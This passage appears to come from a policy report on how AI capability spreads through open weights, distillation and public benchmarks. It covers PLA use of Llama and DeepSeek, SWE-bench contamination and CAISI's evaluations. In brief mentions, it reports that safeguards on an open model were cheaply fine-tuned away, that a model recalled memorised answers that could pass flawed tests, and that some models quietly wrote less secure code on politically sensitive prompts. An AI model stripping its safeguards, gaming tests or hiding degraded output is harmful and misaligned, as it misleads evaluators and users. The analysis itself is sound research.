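W is one of the model's tables of weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables whose product has the same shape as W. A typical table in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 82,000 weights, about 0.3% as many as W.

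Even without LoRA, the project would have needed little compute. If the average record had 500 tokens, which is a guess, one pass through the data would take 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than three hours on one H100. Meta used about 20,000 times as much compute to pretrain the model on a trillion tokens.

The reported gains are small. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that American researchers had also built on LLaMA-13B. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. BLEU and ROUGE count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a wrong answer that reuses the expected phrases can outscore a correct one in different words. If the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, which is common practice, ChatBIT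 had also learned how the reference answers were phrased.

In one of the researchers' examples, according to Cheung, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna didn't. A dataset of military dialogues would contain that kind of fact.

Press coverage made the model sound stronger than this. The Reuters story, as carried by Pakistan Today, says ChatBIT outperformed models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The 90% figure comes from a 2023 comparison in which Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna against the original ChatGPT. It doesn't measure ChatBIT's general ability. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

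Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which forbids military applications and espionage. It also called a single, outdated model irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with 100,000 records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

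Pineau was probably right about the result, but the comparison with pretraining data is misleading. In s1, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples greatly improved a model's performance in mathematics. A hundred thousand examples are plenty for fine-tuning because Meta had already pretrained the model on a trillion tokens.

It isn't certain which licence applied. The Japan Times (2024) carried a version of the story that named the base model as Llama 2, but the name in the paper's abstract is LLaMA-13B, which was used for the original version from February 2023. Meta offered that version to approved researchers for non-commercial use, but somebody leaked the files within about a week, so the Chinese researchers could have obtained the weights without agreeing to any terms.

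ChatBIT shows that PLA researchers were willing to build on an American model and that Meta had no means of stopping them. It is poor evidence that Meta gave the PLA an ability it would otherwise have lacked, because by June 2024 Alibaba had released several open-weight Qwen models that were much better at Chinese than LLaMA-13B, and the team could have used one of them.

Other defence researchers explored more specialised uses of Llama. At the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC, a team had Llama 2 choose general settings for jamming enemy radar while a smaller reinforcement learning system made the quick adjustments. In simulation, this raised the reward score by 25% to 31%, according to Cheung. Researchers at the arms manufacturer Norinco proposed using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Neither project shows that a Llama model has been built into a weapon.

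### What the PLA has bought

After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese military documents increasingly named Chinese models instead. The PLA advertises some of its purchases, and these notices are better evidence of the change than research papers. CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick have reviewed thousands of AI-related notices from a three-year period. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. In other notices, the PLA sought DeepSeek models to help coordinate unmanned vehicles and support propaganda work.

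In an October 2025 story carried by TechCentral, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Qwen. Later notices were less concentrated on DeepSeek. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes records collected by two US House committees. Those records show that in January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support both DeepSeek and Qwen. In May it asked for comments on a project that would run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network without internet access.

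Much of the appeal of open weights is that a military unit can run the model inside its own networks. It can't safely send classified material to a company's API, whether the company is American or Chinese. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes how one PLA unit worked around this before it had better options. The unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, trained a domestic model on the summaries, and ran that model inside military networks. A unit with a downloadable model as good as DeepSeek's can skip the GPT-3.5 step.

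The House committees found a July tender notice for a cyber range, where staff practise attacks on computer systems, that required DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A tender doesn't establish that the buyer has what it requests, and the committees found no case of the military using DeepSeek in a real operation. McFaul and Bresnick found the same two phrases in a March 2025 notice from Anhui Province, so the July notice may repeat an earlier request that nobody had filled.

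*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that several companies, most of them private, have won PLA contracts to build tools on DeepSeek's models. The numbers are small, with dozens of notices in six months on a platform that posts around 25,000 a day. In February 2025, Norinco presented the P60, a combat-support vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour and, according to Reuters, runs on DeepSeek. The presentation doesn't show that the PLA has fielded the vehicle, and Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed existed.

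The research papers are the weakest evidence. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed of the assessments does not measure their quality. Cheung and Lau also cite experts at a PLA artillery academy who considered R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and both have 671 billion weights. The experts may have been thinking of one of the small student models, or may not have known the models well.

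Police forces seem to be at a similar stage. Most of their uses are pilot projects, and Cheung and Lau write that officers mainly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

One of the CSET examples combines nearly every kind of transfer. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which the United States had banned from sale to China, for modelling work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" is most likely the student model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama on R1's answers. If so, the laboratory wanted to run an American open-weight model, improved by a Chinese company, on American chips.

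McFaul and Bresnick conclude that chip controls still matter to the PLA, because it depends on models from commercial laboratories, which the controls can slow down. This argument is reasonable for training models but weaker for running them, since a unit that needs sixteen chips can find them in old stock or on the black market, or buy Huawei chips instead.

### Chinese models in American products

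By 2026 American companies were also adopting Chinese open-weight models. In November, a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found that they were doing so because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading closed ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the main repository of open models over the preceding year. It also reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the committees consulted.

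Download counts overstate use because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. The investigation's case studies are better evidence of use. Airbnb's chief executive had already said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that its Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and that another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Both run on servers in the United States.

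The food delivery company DoorDash reported more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, though its threshold was only $5,000 in computing costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, went further and built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5. The origin became public only when an outside developer recognised the underlying model. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's later confirmation that Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi files. Like the ChatBIT team, Anysphere avoided a pretraining run, but it started with a far better base model.

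American developers also train their models on data generated by Chinese ones. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by open models, including China's Kimi K2.5. Dong's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, a Chinese news report that cites the Financial Times, adds that Inkling's design draws on DeepSeek-V3.

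According to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling itself on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on answers from Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. The company spent most of its post-training compute on reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts, nearly six times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Kimi K2.5's answers gave Inkling a start in post-training and saved the company some money, but most of Inkling's ability must have come from elsewhere. If American accusations against Moonshot are right, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may originally have come from Claude.

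American and French alternatives include Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4. American companies therefore have some choice of domestic open models, but the House committees' ranking suggests that they can get a better one from China.

### Dependence on a file

The House chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread through rural America because it was cheap and later cost $5 billion to remove. The comparison describes how the models have spread better than it describes the danger, because a Qwen model on an American server doesn't send data to Alibaba, and Alibaba can't switch it off. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, although replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

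American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models depend mainly on access to future versions. They could keep the files they have, but those models would slowly fall behind newer ones. Under new Chinese licences, some large companies have to agree their own terms with the developer before they use a model commercially, and there are reports that Beijing has thought about limiting foreigners' access to the best models. The models may also have hidden flaws that ordinary tests would miss. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

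Countries with no AI chip industry of their own have fewer alternatives to open weights and more to gain from them. In November 2025 the government-funded programme AI Singapore released a version of its Southeast Asian language model, Sea-Lion, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google. Hardly any developer in the region could afford to pretrain a comparable model, and American companies have little commercial reason to specialise in Burmese or Tamil.

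By March 2026, developers around the world had made more than 100,000 models from Qwen, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that open release and aggressive pricing create dependencies that extend China's reach in both emerging and advanced economies. Dependence is probably a secondary concern for a ministry choosing between Qwen and no local model.

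### The chips a user still needs

A free model still needs hardware to run on. The memory that the weights take up is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8.

A model with 750 billion weights takes 750 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and 375 gigabytes at 4 bits. Using 4 bits means rounding each weight to one of 16 values instead of 256, which usually reduces accuracy slightly. All the weights have to be in memory even if the model uses only a few per cent of them on each token, because it may use different ones for the next token.

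| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips to hold the weights at 8 bits | Chips to hold the weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 10 | 5 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 8 | 4 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 6 | 3 |

These are minimums, because common 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, which can add about an eighth to the size, and the model needs memory for the text of each conversation. In practice, a user would want a standard server with eight H200s for the 8-bit version, or one with eight H100s for the 4-bit version. Renting eight chips all year at $2 to $3 an hour each costs between $140,000 and $210,000, which a bank, a university or an army can afford.

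The largest models need more memory. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes two versions of Inkling, which has about a trillion weights. The 16-bit version takes up 2,000 gigabytes and the 4-bit version at least 500. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good gaming card.

Changing all the weights of a large model takes much more memory than running it. Ordinary training software stores about 16 bytes for every weight, including the weight itself and several running totals, so a model with 750 billion weights would need about 12,000 gigabytes, the memory of 150 H100s. LoRA avoids most of this memory use by training so few weights.

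The number of chips needed also depends on the number of users. Airbnb's 80,000 interactions a day average just under one a second, which a few servers can probably handle, but a chatbot with tens of millions of users needs thousands of chips. When a model is released openly, whoever runs it supplies the chips instead of the developer, which suits Chinese companies well. Moonshot, for example, has been short of chips for its own subscribers but needs none to serve Cursor's customers.

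### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights

In January 2025, the United States came close to requiring licences to export model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule added a new entry, ECCN 4E091, to the list of controlled technologies. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the licence requirement as worldwide, though exceptions for companies from close allies weakened it considerably.

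The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high for its time. It was 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, and a developer would need about 32,000 H100s for three months to reach it. The rule also applied to some weights that companies produced abroad with advanced chips subject to US controls. Under the rule, American cloud providers were expected to watch for foreign companies that train a large model through a US subsidiary and then transfer the weights to their home country.

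The rule didn't restrict open weights. Published information falls outside the export regulations, and BIS also judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and noted that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting such a model would achieve little when a better one was freely available.

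That last exemption would have let Chinese developers loosen an American export rule by publishing stronger open models. Each such release from DeepSeek or Moonshot would have removed more American closed models from the control.

No company ever had to obtain a licence for weights under the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May (Thompson Hine, 2025), and the Trump administration abandoned enforcement two days before that deadline. BIS has since withdrawn most of the rule. The government can still act against a closed model in other ways, as it did in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5.

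The rule would have done little about the transfers described so far, even if the administration had enforced it. It would have controlled where a company could send its model files, but Alibaba could still have collected Claude's answers, because Claude's customers receive text and never the weights. The rule would have been useful mainly for making companies protect their files better in foreign data centres.

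### Whether to restrict open release

People who want to restrict open release point out that it can't be undone. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair faults. It can't do any of this once the weights are public, and the safeguards are easy to remove. According to the House report as described by Bot Mutiny, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

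The model behind those safeguards can build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites public reports of attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

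Another argument is that it makes little sense for the United States to spend years keeping compute from the PLA and then let an American company publish the weights of a model trained with $100 million worth of compute. ChatBIT made this argument popular in Washington, though it is a weak example technically. An American open-weight model well ahead of anything available in China would be a better example, but there hasn't been one since 2025.

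That is also the main objection to an American restriction, which would remove Ergo and Inkling from the market and leave Kimi, GLM and Qwen. William Hannas of CSET made a similar point about Llama in 2024, telling Reuters that he didn't see how anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar". Even the House chairmen, who are alarmed by Chinese open models, don't propose to restrict American ones. They want the government to help build a competitive American alternative and to keep Chinese models out of federal systems. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation with a similar aim. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans urged President Trump in November to back low-cost American models.

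Open weights also have benefits that closed models can't easily match. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a small country can adapt a model to its languages. Outside researchers can look for hidden behaviour in a model instead of relying on its developer's word. Much of the evidence about distillation exists only because DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI published their weights.

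How much harm a release can do depends mostly on what was already available. Publishing a model slightly weaker than Kimi K3 gives an attacker or a foreign army almost nothing new, but publishing one that is far ahead in cyber attacks or biology gives everyone an ability that only a few companies had. The five-month gap between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model suggests that withholding such a model delays the spread of its abilities. Five months is short, but defenders with access to the closed model could find and repair a lot of vulnerable software in that time.

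Thinking Machines Lab has tried a compromise that fits this reasoning. According to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, published on 5 November 2026, the company offered the new model through its own platform first and planned to release the weights about a week later, after outside safety tests. The delay has little downside, but it only helps if the company is prepared to keep the weights closed when the results are bad, and competitors in Beijing or Hangzhou are not obliged to do the same.

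## How SWE-bench and other public benchmarks pass on knowledge

Developers who are behind can learn from a public benchmark which skill to work on, and from its published scores what other models can already do. If a program can check the answers, they can also produce more tasks of the same kind and train a model on them. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, has helped them in all these ways since 2023.

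### From a repaired bug to a test question

GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss their code, holds a vast record of software repairs. Typically, a user reports a problem (an issue) and a programmer proposes a change that fixes it (a pull request), often with new tests to show that the fix works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into test questions. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been accepted, fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

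The model receives the issue and the code before the fix, but not the tests. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. The average project has 438,000 lines of code and the average human fix edits 33 of them, so much of the difficulty is finding where to edit. In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Earlier programming tests mostly required models to write a few self-contained lines of code. SWE-bench gave AI developers a score to improve, based on the kind of work that companies pay for. Many tasks in the early version were unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experienced engineers had selected from 1,699. Scores on this set soon became standard in announcements of new models.

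The scores also showed which software to build around a model. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lists results in which GPT-4o solved 23.0% of the Verified tasks with a program called SWE-agent and 38.8% with another called Agentless. Both programs are open source, so a follower could gain from the comparison without training anything.

### Turning the test into training material

Jimenez and colleagues also released about 19,000 repairs from 37 other projects for training. These came without a working copy of the software, so a model couldn't run the code and could only imitate the final fix. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight Llama model on these repairs, and it solved 0.70% of SWE-bench.

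For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used SWE-bench's own script to extract 64,689 candidate tasks from other projects. Getting old versions of the software to run was harder. It took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor-hours for just 11 projects, and produced 2,438 working tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted some of these, and the team kept 491 successful transcripts, averaging 19,000 tokens each. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on the transcripts raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. One training pass over these transcripts takes a single H100 about 75 minutes.

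Yang and colleagues removed most of the human work by getting each project running first, then damaging its code and keeping every bug that made a test fail. Some bugs came from a language model, some from mechanical edits such as deleting a condition, and some from undoing old repairs. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The answers from the teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably cost more. It made 17,906 attempts, 36% of which succeeded. With a limit of $2 each, the attempts may have cost up to $36,000.

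| Training set | Published | Student model | Verified score before | Verified score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE | February 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.0% | 64.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% with the program that Yang and colleagues used, so their student reached about two-thirds of its teacher's score. A year later, the Scale-SWE student scored above 58.2%, though it started from a better base model.

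*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which introduced Scale-SWE, argues that real repairs make better training material than invented bugs. In its controlled comparison, SWE-smith did slightly worse than SWE-Gym despite having twenty times as many tasks. Yang and colleagues had found SWE-smith better at equal size, but they used a different agent program and mix of teachers, so their comparison is weaker. Their tests of the individual methods are more informative. Bugs made by undoing repairs worked best, though their lead over mechanical edits and functions rewritten from scratch was within the margin of error. Simply asking a model to insert a bug worked worst. Some artificial bugs may therefore be nearly as useful as real ones.

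The training sets have kept growing. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) introduced a test of 1,632 tasks in seven programming languages and released another 4,723 tasks for reinforcement learning. *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists later collections that cover 20 languages or contain about a million tasks.

Chinese developers use the same method. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), feedback from software tests helped train Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1. These companies may have used the public training sets or built their own. Alibaba at least knew the method well, since one of the researchers behind SWE-smith worked on its Qwen team. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base, and the company attributes all of the newer model's improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

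A weak model gains little from tasks alone. When Pan and colleagues trained their fine-tuned student model on its own successful attempts in a general-purpose agent, it didn't improve. Its earlier gains had come from transcripts of GPT-4o and Claude. Both teams released their transcripts publicly, so anyone could download thousands of examples of Claude repairing code without an Anthropic account, though this is a tiny number compared with the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

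Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing, some of it on ordinary processors. SWE-smith allows up to two minutes to run a project's tests. DeepSeek used roughly 5 million attempts for R1-Zero, and checking that many at two minutes each would take about 170,000 machine-hours. Export controls on AI chips don't prevent a Chinese company from buying the machines to run these tests.

### Where SWE-bench stands in 2026

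OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests require a function name that the issue never mentions, and others check for additional fixes from the same pull request.

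Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could recall specific fixes or issue texts. Gemini reproduced one issue and its fix from little more than the task's ID. In another case, GPT-5.2 was working on a task whose tests required a setting that the task didn't mention. Its reasoning trace showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software, which could help it pass the flawed tests.

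About 16% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, so scores would stop at about 84% if no model could pass them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since measured a score of 89.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Unless CAISI gave partial credit, which its description of the scoring doesn't rule out, Mythos Preview must have passed some of the flawed tests through memory or good guesses. A difference of a few points near the top is now weak evidence of which developer has the better programming model, but the rise in Qwen's score from 7% to 40% is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

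OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found much less contamination. Researchers now also cite a second version of SWE-bench Pro, for example in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). A benchmark that is no longer a good measure can still help a follower, because the method for making its tasks works as well as before.

### CritPt and the shortage of hard questions

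SWE-bench's method depends on GitHub, where programmers have already written both the problems and the checks. Research physics has no such supply. AI researchers and physicists from nearly all the main branches of physics spent nine months building CritPt, a benchmark of research problems in the style of unpublished work, according to *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025). The physicists based every problem on their own research.

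Lambert uses the CritPt benchmark to illustrate a subject where American models are far ahead and their answers could help a trailing developer get started. The developer would also need a set of problems, which Lambert thinks are now often harder to get, especially if the developer also wants to use them for reinforcement learning later.

A teacher model's answers matter because reinforcement learning, including the GRPO method behind R1, gets nothing useful from a problem the model always fails. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raises the success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%, and the model can start to learn from its own attempts. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a modest number of good answers could save a lot of compute early in training.

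CritPt's public problems would be of limited help with this. A developer can learn from them which kind of physics to aim for, but there are too few to train on at the scale GitHub allows, and they would no longer be a fair test of a model trained on them.

### Why familiar tests flatter some models

Contamination means that a model's training data included a test's questions or answers. It can happen by accident, since developers train on large parts of the public web, where SWE-bench's fixes are available. Training to the test means choosing data, settings and practice tasks that raise a particular score, which a developer can do without ever looking at the answers. SWE-Gym guards against contamination by leaving out the 12 projects that SWE-bench uses. However, its student model still trained on tasks in the same form as SWE-bench's, with Python projects, GitHub issues and hidden tests,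 so its score may have risen more than its general programming skill.

Distilled models are probably more prone to this because the developer chooses what to ask the teacher and has an incentive to ask about subjects that well-known tests cover. Epoch AI warns that such models may be "benchmaxxed", or good at specific benchmarks and weaker elsewhere. It estimates that distilling R1 saved several times the pretraining compute measured by the science test GPQA Diamond, but several orders of magnitude measured by the mathematics test MATH. A gain in general ability would probably have been more even across the two tests. Contamination may also be indirect. If Claude remembers a Django fix and uses it in a transcript, a student trained on that transcript can learn the fix without seeing the original. This follows from how distillation works, but OpenAI's audit didn't test for it.

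A sudden drop in a model's score on a new test is weak evidence by itself that the model was trained to do well on the old one. According to eWeek, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, and 28.3 on version 3.0. The newer version may simply be harder, so the drop would have to be compared with those of comparable American models to tell whether GLM-5.3 was trained for the older version.

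### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI makes that kind of comparison, and some of its tests are not public. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which it chose before seeing the results. Two were held out, so developers shouldn't have been able to train on them. One was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language and hidden tests check the result.

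CAISI combines the scores with a method from school testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

The software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance of success.

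CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, but it was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. The eight-month figure depends partly on CAISI's decision to give five subjects equal weight, because the gap varied by subject. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but scored 46% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, against 79% for GPT-5.5.

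In July, CAISI published similar results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which it judged about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. Zhipu had ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
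| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | No | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Yes | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The Chinese models look much worse on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, as one would expect if they had been trained to do well on the public test. But scores near the top of a scale are squeezed together, so odds give a fairer comparison. Measured by odds, Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by a factor of about 2.2 on both tests, while GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 1.4 on SWE-bench Verified to 5.0 on PortBench. The result therefore depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. PortBench also measures a different skill, since rewriting a whole program is unlike fixing one bug. The table is good evidence that GLM-5.2 was behind in software engineering,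 but it doesn't show whether the weaker PortBench results reflect inflated public scores or a real weakness in longer work.

Chinese models trail badly on ExploitBench, even though the benchmark is public. It asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest example. Taboga notes that it ranked just behind Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. But it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

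That result comes from *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, and the evaluators had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability.

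Chinese developers' models sometimes do better on held-out tests. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, did about as well on them as an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot can hardly have trained on networks that UK AISI had only just introduced, so this result is strong evidence of general skill in cyber attacks.

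### What secrecy costs

OpenAI wants more benchmarks that experts write privately. The case for them as measures is strong, but they are less effective at keeping knowledge from rivals. Hiding PortBench's tasks protects CAISI's measurement, but a one-sentence description of the benchmark is enough for a competitor to build a similar training set. The competitor can take any command-line program, have a model rewrite it in another language, and check whether the two versions give the same output. Withholding problems would deny a competitor much more in research physics, where each good problem takes an expert's time.

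Keeping a benchmark private also makes claims based on it harder to check. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read every task and test. Nobody outside CAISI can do the same for PortBench, which might also contain tests that reject correct programs. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls through BIS, so Chinese developers have reason to distrust a result they can't inspect. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report had only a short paragraph. The American models compared with Kimi K3 on ExploitBench were unnamed, so that result is hard to reproduce even though the benchmark is public.

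Private tests can leak too. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but accessed the American ones through cloud services, so the American companies or their cloud partners could in principle have recorded PortBench's questions. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its hidden puzzles "semi-private" because outsiders may have seen them during earlier tests.

Jimenez and colleagues suggested continually adding new repair tasks to SWE-bench, so that evaluators could test a model on problems that appeared after its training. This keeps the test public, but each batch stays out of training data for only a few months. Evaluators could also keep tasks private until they have replacements, then publish the old ones. Outsiders could then check old results, and rivals would get the training material later than they do now.

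## How far borrowed knowledge makes up for a tenfold compute gap

MiniMax and Zhipu AI together had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025, so if their budgets were similar, each had less than a twentieth. Even so, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scores 150, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130.

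Epoch AI's April essay on catching up considers three options for a company short of compute: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on rivals' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that company more than it helps competitors with more compute. For example, if both sides learn to train twice as efficiently, a tenfold gap stays the same.

### Inventing better methods

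DeepSeek has shown that a company with little compute can have good ideas. Besides GRPO, it invented multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about each conversation so that one chip can serve more users. A shortage of chips may even encourage such work. A risky design that fails loses less money in a small training run than in a huge one, so companies with huge runs have more reason to stick to designs they trust.

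But new ideas need testing, and the richer companies can run many more experiments. They also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI admits that these ideas may not have needed much compute, but still expects the richer companies to innovate faster.

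Some methods also work better in larger training runs. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments with algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which the savings grew with the amount of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A design that uses only part of the model on each token might reduce the compute needed 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A company with more compute could therefore gain more from the same paper than a company with less.

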